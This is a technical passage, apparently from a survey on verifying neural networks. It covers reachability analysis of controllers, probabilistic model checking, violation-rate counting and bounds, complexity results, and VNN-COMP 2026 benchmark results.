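| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advisory | 10 | Mixed, under 0.4 seconds each |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Verified by three tools, 0.6 to 4.1 seconds; violated according to immrax |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 20 | One verified by two tools, 67 and 825 seconds; the other violated |
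| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Violated, 1.9 to 6.8 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Verified by three tools, 3.2 to 7.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Verified by CORA in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 30 | Both verified, 2.3 to 412 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unsolved |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | Verified only for a smaller set of starting states, 227 seconds |

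Some benchmarks have several versions, so there are 23 problems in all. For 21 of them, at least one tool settled the problem as stated, verifying the property in 14 and finding a violation in 7. Sasaki and colleagues report that these verdicts had hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become faster, cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and their size does not explain which benchmarks are hard. The cart and pole has only four plant variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA verified it only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states. On the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs appeared stable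 while its reachable set grew out of control, much like the independent intervals in the lane example.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its curved specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting states probably make it harder. At the nearest starting position the limit is about 0.403, and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396, so almost any over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach verified the benchmark when the range of starting velocities was halved.

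Splitting the set of starting states can make an analysis succeed where it would otherwise fail, but it adds computing time. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, while CORA took half a minute. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's specification only when each starting range was made a hundred times narrower.

Training can also make verification easier. The navigation benchmark has one controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. Both are safe under the specification, but CORA needed 412 seconds to prove this for the first controller and 2.3 seconds for the second.

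### What the proofs assume

Every verified result in the competition holds only up to a fixed time. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly and the controller must keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. According to the benchmark's equations, the car in front is still braking when those 5 seconds end, and moving at roughly 23 metres per second. An invariant that contains the final reachable set would extend the proof beyond that point, as in the lane example, but the specification does not require one.

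The proofs also depend on the model of the plant and on when the controller acts. For the single pendulum, three tools verified the specification under the assumption that the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The developers of immrax used the same network, pendulum and starting states but assumed continuous updates, and they found a run that violates the specification. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already noted that this assumption led to different results for the single pendulum and for attitude control. The 2026 report contradicts itself on attitude control, listing immrax's result as a violation in its table but as a successful verification in its text.

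In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the plant includes a pilot. An aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below it, and a set of nine networks advises the pilot once per second. The specification requires a vertical separation of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten steps, for every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to the advice. The tools checked only simpler cases, in which the pilot either always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

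For starting descent rates of 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, at least one of these assumptions leads to a violation, which refutes the full specification. At 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay apart under both assumptions. This result does not prove the full specification, because a pilot could choose differently from one second to the next, and the choice that looks worst now may not be worst after the next advisory.

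### Policies in a random environment

Reachability analysis treats every disturbance within the bounds alike, however unlikely. If some risk is unavoidable, it is useful to know how probable a failure is. Probabilistic model checking computes this probability for systems with a finite number of states and known probabilities. Here the network is the policy, the rule that chooses an action in each state. Before the policy is fixed, the model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible actions in each state and the probabilities of their outcomes. Once the network has chosen an action in every state, only the outcomes are random, and the model becomes a Markov chain.

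For example, a warehouse robot has to cross an aisle and then dock. In the aisle it can drive fast or slowly:

| Place and action | Moves on | Stays in the aisle or returns to it | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle, fast | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Aisle, slow | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Dock | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Suppose that the network drives fast in the aisle. Let p be the probability that a robot in the aisle eventually crashes. From the dock, the robot crashes only if it first returns to the aisle, so that probability is 0.1p. This gives

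p = 0.05 + 0.15p + 0.8 · 0.1p,

and so p is about 6.5%. If the network drives slowly instead, p is about 2.2%. An ordinary model checker would report only that a crash is possible in both cases. The calculation has no time limit, because the equation accounts for any number of returns to the aisle.

The checker runs the network once in each reachable state and records the action. It doesn't use the network's internal structure, so the method works with any activation function and with large networks. COOL-MC, a tool built around the model checker Storm, checks learned policies this way. The number of states again limits the method. Continuous variables have to be rounded to a grid first, and the result then applies to the rounded model.

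The policy itself can also be random. Pensieve's original network outputs a probability for each picture quality, and Eliyahu and colleagues had to train a version that always picks the most probable one, because whiRL can't handle random choices. They suggest probabilistic model checking for policies that choose randomly. In the warehouse example, a network that drives fast half of the time and slowly the other half has a crash probability of about 4.9%, calculated by using averaged probabilities in the same equation.

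The answer is exact for the model, but the probabilities in the model are usually estimates. If driving fast actually causes a crash 10% of the time and leaves the robot in the aisle 10% of the time, p rises from 6.5% to about 12%.

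## How often does a property fail?

Two warehouse policies that both risk a crash get the same yes-or-no verdict, but probabilistic model checking can tell them apart. For single runs of a network, such a verdict also leaves out how many noise vectors cause a failure. At 10% noise, the small two-input network is not robust at its first seed, (10, 6). Only 4 of the 441 whole-percentage noise vectors change its class, but the verdict would be the same if 440 did. One of the four, −8% on x1 with +10% on x2, changes the class only through a tie.

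*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the share of inputs that violate a specification. Engineers could use this rate to choose between networks that all violate the same property, as most of the ACAS Xu networks do with property 2. For the first seed, 4 of the 441 noise vectors on the grid fail, a rate of about 0.9%. If noise can take any value up to 10%, the rate is 1/240, or about 0.4%. The grid's rate is higher because all four failing vectors lie on the edge of the box, and a coarse grid gives the edge too much weight.

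### What a sample without failures establishes

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate is to test random inputs. If a tester makes 300 random draws from the 441 noise vectors, with repeats allowed, the chance of missing all four harmful ones is (437/441)^300, or about 6.5%.

That tester can put a limit on the violation rate, though not prove robustness. If 1% or more of the vectors were harmful, 300 draws would miss them all with a probability of at most 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, which is true here. The confidence is less than 100% because the sample could have missed the harmful vectors by chance. To show with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 6,905 samples without a failure.

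These sample sizes do not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so the method works even for a large language model. For example, an analyst could draw 50 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender. If a judge finds no bias in the answers to any pair, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate of biased pairs is below 6%. This bound would apply only to the kind of prompts sampled, and it could be wrong if the judge makes mistakes.

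### Exact counts and guaranteed bounds

An ordinary verifier can also calculate the violation rate exactly. Marzari and colleagues use it to check whether any input in a box violates the specification and whether any input satisfies it. If the first query is UNSAT, the violation rate in the box is zero, and if the second is UNSAT, the rate is 100%. Otherwise they halve the box and repeat both queries on each half. For the first seed at 10% noise, two cuts prove three quarters of the box safe, because a failure requires both a lower x1 and a higher x2.

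On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took more than three hours. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues therefore developed CountingProVe, which repeatedly samples some violations, cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, it counts the violations in the remaining box and multiplies that count by 2^s.

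One such estimate can be far off, but its average over all random choices is the true value. A non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. CountingProVe therefore divides each estimate by 2^β and keeps the smallest of t results. This exceeds the true value only if all t results do, which has a probability below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 1/128, so the smallest result is a lower bound with more than 99% confidence. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound. Either bound could be wrong, so the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be about 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% in the paper.

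For one two-input network, CountingProVe gave a range of 19.7% to 22.6% for the violation rate in 42 minutes. The exact count took 234 minutes and gave 20.78%. For property 2 on ACAS Xu network 2_7, CountingProVe gave a range of 2.35% to 5.22% in four hours. Earlier counting tools, such as NPAQ by Baluta and colleagues (2019), handle only binarised networks. Marzari and colleagues note that binarising an ordinary network generally does not preserve its violations, so a count for the binarised version would not apply to the original.

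Boetius and colleagues also bound violation rates, using the branch-and-bound method they apply to group fairness. The bounds are valid whenever the analyst stops the calculation. The table shows their results for property 2, along with exact rates from an older tool, ProVe_SLR.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
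| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 4_9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 hours 21 minutes |
| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 hours 35 minutes |

All three networks violate the property, but network 5_8 does so about 15 times as often as network 4_9. A sampling tool, ε-ProVe, took 20 to 65 seconds to give upper bounds with 99.9% confidence. For networks 4_3 and 5_8, the guaranteed upper bounds were lower than ε-ProVe's after only 10 seconds, so accepting a small chance of error did not always save time.

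Boetius and colleagues also calculated bounds on how often ACAS Xu network 1_1 gives each of its five advisories when two of its inputs vary around a reference point. The 125 calculations took an average of 21 seconds each, while an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, had a published average of 33 minutes on faster hardware. But their program does not account for rounding errors in the probabilities, so the bounds are certain only in exact arithmetic.

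### Storm and the leukaemia network

FANNet computes the probability of a correct classification when it uses Storm instead of nuXmv. For the small network's first seed at 10% noise, that probability would be 437/441, or about 99.1%, if all 441 vectors were equally likely.

Bhatti, Naseer and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal Approach to Identifying the Impact of Noise on Neural Networks*, applied Storm to a leukaemia classifier. Under relative noise, the probability of a correct classification stayed at 1 up to the 11% tolerance that nuXmv had found, then fell slowly for only one class. The paper contradicts itself about which class, but Naseer's thesis identifies it as AML. This bias matches the experiment on ten leukaemia networks, as does the fifth gene's contrast between negative and positive noise. The third gene showed the opposite contrast.

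Naseer repeated the analysis with L1, L2 and L∞ noise, increased in steps of 0.01, on inputs normalised to between 0 and 1. The noise tolerance was smaller than the first step, the class bias was no longer visible, and under L∞ noise the five genes showed no noticeable difference in sensitivity. Naseer concludes that Lp noise is inadequate for studying properties beyond robustness when inputs have different ranges.

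The experiment does not establish this, because the two kinds of noise were on different scales. Naseer's explanation is that 0.01 units of noise would change a reading of 10,000 by 100, which may be unrealistic, but a reading of 100 by only 1, which is likely. Both changes are 1% of the reading, so relative noise would affect the two readings in the same way. If 0.01 always meant 1% of the reading, the network would also tolerate L∞ noise of 0.11.

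A more likely explanation is that 0.01 means 1% of an input's range. For a gene that ranges from 0 to 10,000, this is 100 units, which is 1% of a reading of 10,000 but 100% of a reading of 100. The Lp experiments may therefore have started with noise far above the tolerance, where differences between classes and genes are harder to see. Repeating them in steps of 0.001 or less would test this. If the bias appeared under Lp noise too, the difference was one of scale; if it did not, the bias would depend on the noise model, as it does for the two seeds of the small network. Even then, the better model would be the one that matches the errors of the laboratory's instruments.

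### QuanDA

Storm has to account for every noise value, which is impractical for large input regions. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique therefore developed QuanDA, a sampling method that Naseer's thesis describes in detail. It estimates how the values of each neuron are distributed, layer by layer:

1. It uses interval arithmetic to find a range for every neuron and divides each range into five equal parts, called strata.
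2. It samples from every combination of the strata of a layer's inputs and records which stratum each neuron in the next layer falls into. With five inputs there are 3,125 combinations. A layer of 50 neurons would have about 10^35, so QuanDA splits large layers into groups.
3. It weights the results by the probability of each input stratum and passes the new probabilities to the next layer.
4. It repeats the whole estimate n times and takes the average.

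The number of repetitions needed comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the average of n repetitions differs from its expected value by t or more with a probability of at most 2·e^(−2nt²). Naseer chose t = 0.05 and a confidence of 87%, which requires 547 repetitions. One repetition for a safety property takes 4.5 minutes, so 547 would take about 41 hours if run one after another. The calculation ran about 3,600 times faster on the graphics processor than on a single processor thread, though Naseer measured this only on the first hidden layer.

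Naseer tested QuanDA on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each. Even when all inputs in the region were equally likely, the values of the hidden neurons were not evenly distributed, and some ReLUs almost always gave zero. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that treat all possible outputs as equally likely.

QuanDA's safety estimates, however, contradict earlier proofs. Katz and colleagues proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks, so it holds on those networks with probability 1. QuanDA puts that probability at 0.01 or less on 41 networks, at least 37 of which must be among those with proofs. Reading the figures as probabilities of failure would not remove the contradiction. For the property that forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder ahead is flying away (number 4 in the original list, number 3 in the thesis), QuanDA's figures range from 0.40 to 0.99,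 although Katz and colleagues proved it on 42 networks. For property 2 on network 4_3, QuanDA's figure is 0.32, while the exact violation rate is 1.43%.

The confidence interval does not reveal such errors. Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the average is close to what the procedure would give if repeated endlessly, and that value could still differ from the true probability. Naseer also states that the bounds apply to individual layers, not to the final output.

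Some of QuanDA's error probably comes from passing on probabilities for each neuron separately, which loses the dependence between neurons. In the small network, a high x2 lowers h1 and raises h2. With 10% noise and all points in the box equally likely, the first seed fails with a probability of 1/240. If h1 and h2 keep their own distributions but vary independently, the probability falls to 1/2,160. More repetitions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. The intervals in the first step lose the same dependence, so the strata of later layers may cover many values that the neurons never take.

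### Reachable sets that cover most outputs

NNV3 can also use samples to build a reachable set for a network that is too large for sound analysis. Its probabilistic mode first searches randomly for a counterexample. If it finds none, it trains a simpler surrogate network to imitate the original and calculates the surrogate's reachable set. It then compares the two networks on fresh calibration inputs and enlarges the reachable set to allow for the surrogate's errors.

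Conformal inference, a statistical method for predicting the range of new observations, determines how much to enlarge the set. The tool ranks the calibration errors and uses one of the largest as its limit. Suppose it uses the second-largest of m errors. The limit is then too low to cover 99.9% of new inputs only if at most one calibration error was among the worst 0.1%. The probability of this is

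0.999^m + m · 0.001 · 0.999^(m−1),

which is just below 0.001 when m is 9,230.

Tumlin and colleagues used NNV3 to check three properties of TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, with 9,230 calibration inputs for each property. It returned UNSAT for all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each. With at least 99.9% confidence, the reachable set contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs from the sampling distribution. Tumlin and colleagues state that the set is not an over-approximation and may omit some outputs. An UNSAT verdict in this mode therefore does not rule out a counterexample.

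A plain random test of 6,905 inputs would give the same guarantee for one of these properties if none of the inputs violated it. But an analyst can check the reachable set against further specifications for the same input region, including ones written later, without weakening the guarantee. NNV3 can also use the set in later steps of an analysis.

The joint guarantee matters most for networks with many outputs, such as those that assign a class to every pixel. If an analyst certifies each of 1,000 pixels separately with 99.9% probability, the 0.1% error probabilities add up to 100%, so the certificates may guarantee nothing about the whole image. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) instead use a single set for all the outputs. They point out that a poorly trained surrogate leaves the guarantee valid but makes the set too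 large to be useful. Their improved version replaces the trained surrogate with the original network plus a "clipping block", which is based on a convex region around sampled outputs.

### The choice of distribution

All these probabilities depend on how likely each input is. The table shows the probability that the first seed fails under different assumptions about that likelihood, with the network and the failing inputs unchanged.

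| Assumption about the noise | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent normal noise on each input, with a standard deviation of 3% | About 0.001% |
| All points within the 10% bound equally likely | 0.42% |
| All 441 whole-percentage vectors equally likely | 0.91% |
| x1 always reads 10% low, and noise on x2 is evenly spread up to 10% | 8.3% |
| An adversary chooses the noise within the 10% bound | 100% |

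The ACAS Xu violation rates and QuanDA's estimates treat all inputs in the region as equally likely, but some real encounters between aircraft are more likely than others. Boetius and colleagues' method can use other distributions if the probability of a box is easy to calculate. The conformal guarantee applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, so it would not cover images from a camera with a new kind of fault.

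A small failure rate can also mean frequent failures. A network that processes 30 camera images a second could fail every 33 seconds on average and still meet a 99.9% guarantee.

A low failure rate offers little protection against an adversary, who does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a detector fails whenever 20 particular pixels are all brighter than in the original image. If random noise is equally likely to brighten or darken each pixel, only about one noisy image in a million causes the failure. A test with 9,230 samples would almost certainly miss it, and a guarantee that the detector is correct on 99.9% of noisy images allows it. An attacker who can read the network's weights may find those pixels with a gradient-based search and brighten them all. Only a sound proof that covers the whole noise region rules out such a failure.

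## How large a network can be checked, and what stops the methods?

The worst-case time for a sound proof grows exponentially with network size, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, the winning tool settled every question about a 138-million-parameter image classifier. On another benchmark, with a 275-parameter network, only two of the thirteen tools proved anything.

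### Why the worst case is exponential

Once a verifier fixes the state of every undecided ReLU (one that could be active or inactive), the remaining problem is linear and quick to solve, but k such ReLUs can have 2^k combinations of states. Verifiers can often rule out many combinations at once, but there is strong evidence that no method can always avoid an exponential search.

Complexity theory suggests that no method can quickly check every ReLU network. Whether a network meets a specification is a question in co-NP, the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is a counterexample. The question is also co-NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in co-NP. Such a method exists only if P = NP, that is, if every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find,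 which most researchers doubt.

Wurm shows that the problem is hard by turning 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the goal is to determine whether some assignment makes every clause true.

1. Each variable a becomes an input z, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. Two ReLUs compute 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), which is 1 if a is true and 0 if it is false. Two more ReLUs do the same for "not a".
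3. For each clause, s is the sum of its three values. Two ReLUs compute ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
4. The output M adds up the results for all m clauses.

The specification "M is always less than m" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers M. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses has about 10^30 possible assignments, but the corresponding network has only 1,201 ReLUs.

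VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this kind, built from 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100. The star-set tool NNV found a solution to each of the 50 solvable puzzles but could not prove any of the other 50 unsolvable.

Trained networks may be easier to verify than these artificial ones. However, Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that adding small random noise to every weight does not make verification fast on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly.

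### How the form of a property changes the difficulty

Properties of a network are written with the quantifiers "for every input" and "there is an input". Wurm shows that, for piecewise linear networks, the order of these quantifiers determines how hard a property can be to check. The result follows from a theorem Sontag proved in 1985 and requires the quantifiers to range over inputs, not weights.

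| Question | Quantifiers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output stay within its limits? Is the network monotonic? Does it pass the flip test? | For every input or pair of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Can a patch with pixel values from a finite list force a certain class? | There is a patch such that, for every input | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher |
| Can errors in the weights cause an unsafe output? | There are weights, and there is an input | ∃ℝ-complete |
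| Does a specification about individual bits hold in finite-precision arithmetic? | Set by the specification | PSPACE-complete |
| How many of a finite set of inputs violate the specification? | None, because it is a count | #P-complete |
| Does any input sequence make a recurrent network answer "yes"? | There is a sequence of any length | Undecidable |

Monotonicity compares two runs, but its definition uses only "for every", so it stays in co-NP. To show that it is also co-NP-complete, Wurm defines g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)), which is zero everywhere if the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 otherwise. Another unit computes ReLU(g − t), where t is a new input between 0 and 1. If g is always zero, this output is constant. If g is positive anywhere, raising t lowers the output there, so the network is not monotonic in t. Deciding monotonicity therefore decides whether the puzzle has a solution.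 A similar construction works for the flip test, which Wurm calls counterfactual fairness.

Backdoors are harder to detect. An attacker who supplies training data can teach a network to assign a certain class to any image that contains a particular patch, called a trigger. To find a trigger, a verifier has to search for a patch that works on every image. If the patch has nine grey pixels with 256 values each, there are about 5·10^21 candidates, and confirming any one of them requires a proof about all images. The problem belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and co-NP. Wurm concludes that no method can detect triggers with a polynomial number of robustness queries unless that hierarchy collapses.

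This proof depends on the finite list of pixel values. If a patch value can be any real number, an input can be ½, which makes both "a" and "not a" false in the puzzle network. The translation from the puzzle then fails, and nobody has shown whether the continuous problem is equally hard.

Verification becomes nonlinear when weights are uncertain, because a network multiplies its weights by values that may themselves depend on other weights. If the input is 1 and passes through two weights v and w in turn, the output is v·w, and requiring it to be 1 forces w = 1/v. By combining such constraints, Wurm shows that verification with uncertain weights is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. No one has shown that this class lies within the polynomial hierarchy. The result holds even when each weight can vary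 only slightly. It also holds for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed.

Verification remains hard in finite precision, even though the number of possible inputs is finite. Five 32-bit inputs allow about 10^48 combinations. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in finite-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification describes individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the input size, however long that takes, and it includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. For an ordinary specification at a fixed width such as 32 bits, a failing input is still a short proof that the network violates the specification, so the extra difficulty probably comes from the bit-level specifications.

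Calculating an exact violation rate requires counting the inputs that violate the property. In the puzzle network, the number of 0-or-1 inputs with M = m equals the number of solutions to the puzzle. Counting those solutions is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that correspond to NP. Researchers expect #P-complete problems to be harder than deciding whether a solution exists.

As Bollig discusses, no algorithm can decide for every recurrent network whether at least one input sequence leads it to answer "yes". The difficulty arises when both the length of the sequences and the precision of the stored values are unlimited. If each stored value has 32 bits, the network has finitely many states and an exhaustive search would eventually end, though perhaps not in a practical time. The argument does not apply to a transformer with a fixed number of inputs, because such a network performs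 a fixed number of steps.

### The sizes that different methods have reached

| Method | Largest network | What the tools established |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking with FANNet+ | 622 parameters | Noise tolerance at listed seeds |
| FANNet+ on parts of the input region | 13,305 parameters | Violations only, no proofs |
| Two joined copies, for all inputs | 50 neurons | Fairness above a confidence threshold |
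| Joined copies for successive time steps | 48 neurons, eight copies | No violation found within eight steps |
| Reachability analysis of a closed loop | About 1,000 neurons | Safety up to a fixed time |
| Exact star sets | 300 ReLUs | The complete reachable set |
| Zonotopes with branch and bound | 138 million parameters | Robustness in 15 of 18 instances |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | 138 million parameters | Robustness in 18 of 18 instances |

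The table doesn't rank the methods, because its rows cover different verification problems. A robustness proof for one image covers a small region of the input space and a single run of the network, while a fairness proof may have to cover the whole input space and two runs. The table also lists only networks from the experiments compared here, and some tools may be able to handle larger ones.

### Robustness and other properties in the competition

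The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances, with average time limits from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them. Vibecheck solved 92%, the zonotope tool PyRAT 79%, NNV 59%, and SuperSimple, which has no branch and bound, 46%. These shares depend heavily on the mix of benchmarks, since almost a third of the instances involve two small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

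The first table shows five of the robustness benchmarks from Ladner and colleagues. The last three columns give the number of instances each tool solved, with either a proof or a counterexample.

| Robustness benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 110 | 90 |
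| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 | 105 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 | 0 |

The second table shows benchmarks with other properties.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
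| Image generators: is the car at the requested distance? | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Lattice networks: does the output stay on one side of a limit? | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| Databases and video streaming: error limits and monotonicity | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 163 | 31 |
| Power grids: does the plan respect physical limits? | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 68 | 40 | 19 |
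| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 177 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 9 |

The largest network appears in a robustness benchmark, but some networks in the second table also have tens of millions of parameters. The two groups differ much more in the number of inputs, which is at most 402 in the second table. α,β-CROWN left 209 main-track instances unsolved, 206 of which are robustness questions about images. This doesn't show that other properties are easier in general, because nobody proposed an equally demanding test of a property such as monotonicity for a network with thousands of inputs.

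The VGG16 result is also narrower than the network's 138 million parameters suggest, because some of its specifications let only one pixel change, though others let every pixel change. NNV's totals may include weaker results, because for large networks the tool can use a sampling mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

A tool can solve an instance by finding a violation instead of proving the property. For the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, and no tool proved any instance. In the extended track, the tools solved all six instances of an aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs by finding violations. The track also contains 50 instances named for monotonicity on ACAS Xu. Four tools solved all 50, again by finding violations, so these results don't measure how hard it is to prove that a network of this size is monotonic.

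Kaulen and colleagues list the same sizes for VGG16 and the vision transformers in 2025. That year, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances of the main track and NNV solved 1,101. The set of benchmarks has changed since then, so the difference in totals between years does not measure a year's progress.

Noise tolerance is measured with a series of robustness queries, so these results also indicate how much computing time it would need. With the VGG16 limit of about 20 minutes per query, running ten queries on each of 100 images could take up to about 333 hours of computing.

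### What determines the cost

The number of undecided ReLUs matters more than the total number. For a small change to one image, bound propagation can often prove that most ReLUs keep their state, which leaves few to split.

The number of inputs limits how many combinations of ReLU states can occur. Suppose a network has two inputs and 50 ReLUs in its first layer. Each ReLU switches along a straight line, and 50 lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, so at most 1,276 of the 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations are possible in that layer. With five inputs the limit is about 2.4 million, and with 50 inputs all of them can occur. When there are few inputs, a verifier can also split the input region instead of the ReLUs. This helps explain why tools can verify image generators with 68 million parameters and five inputs.

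A wider region makes more ReLUs undecided and loosens the bounds. In the small two-input network, none is undecided at the first seed with 10% noise, and one is with 30%. But training can outweigh the width of the region. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen proposed a benchmark based on networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues give the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with 1,000 seconds for each image:

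| Network and largest change to each colour value | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wider network | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for a change of 8/255 timed out less often than those trained for 2/255, although each region was four times as wide in every direction. They were also much less accurate. Widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts at 2/255 but made almost no difference at 8/255.

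Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in cost. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but contains more undecided ReLUs. For the small network with 10% noise, the first unit ReLU(x1 − x2) is always active. An equivalent expression in this region is

4 + ReLU(x1 − x2 − 4) − ReLU(4 − x1 + x2).

The value is the same, but both new ReLUs are undecided. A method that branches on ReLUs may have to consider four cases instead of one.

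Properties that involve several runs also take more computation to check, because each extra copy of the network adds its own undecided ReLUs. Noise in the weights increases computation too. Tumlin and colleagues explain that wide or multiple noisy layers add many variables to a star set, which slows down the linear programs in later layers.

The quadrotor benchmark shows that even a tiny network can be hard to verify. Its network contains the controller, a model of the quadrotor and a Lyapunov function, a quantity that has to fall as the system approaches its target. Each instance covers a ring of states instead of a small neighbourhood of one state, which is probably part of the difficulty. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any instances. They proved the 68 that hold, taking less than half a minute for each instance.

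### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention layers to calculate how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. These layers multiply values that both depend on the input, and they apply the softmax function. Splitting a ReLU network into enough cases makes each case linear, but this doesn't work for attention layers because neither operation is piecewise linear.

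For example, the product x·(1 − x) has a true maximum of 0.25 for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives an upper bound of 1. Splitting the range into 50 equal pieces lowers the bound to 0.26, but no finite number of pieces lowers it to exactly 0.25. A verifier that uses only such splits can prove a requirement that holds with some margin, but may never finish if the required limit equals the true maximum.

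The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and three attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed this benchmark, kept the networks small and replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The networks classify about 60% of clean images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances for changes of at most 1/255 to each colour value, with a limit of 100 seconds. The developers had removed instances that simple bound propagation could prove and those in which an attack found a counterexample, so this is not the success rate for ordinary images.

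Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 instances hold, 77 more than the winner proved. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the difference. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT solved only 49 of 200 instances, and elsewhere in the competition it gave ten answers that counted as incorrect. The organisers penalise a false "holds" only when a tool produces a valid counterexample, and the selection had removed the instances where a counterexample was easy to find. ACT may have a much better method for attention, or some of its verdicts may be wrong.

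A language model with a billion parameters is more than 10,000 times as large as these transformers. The competition's sentence benchmark avoids this problem by verifying only a small classifier, which takes a language model's output of 30 numbers for each sentence. Each proof covers a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. It does not cover the language model itself, and another rewording could fall outside the box.

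### Ways to reduce the cost

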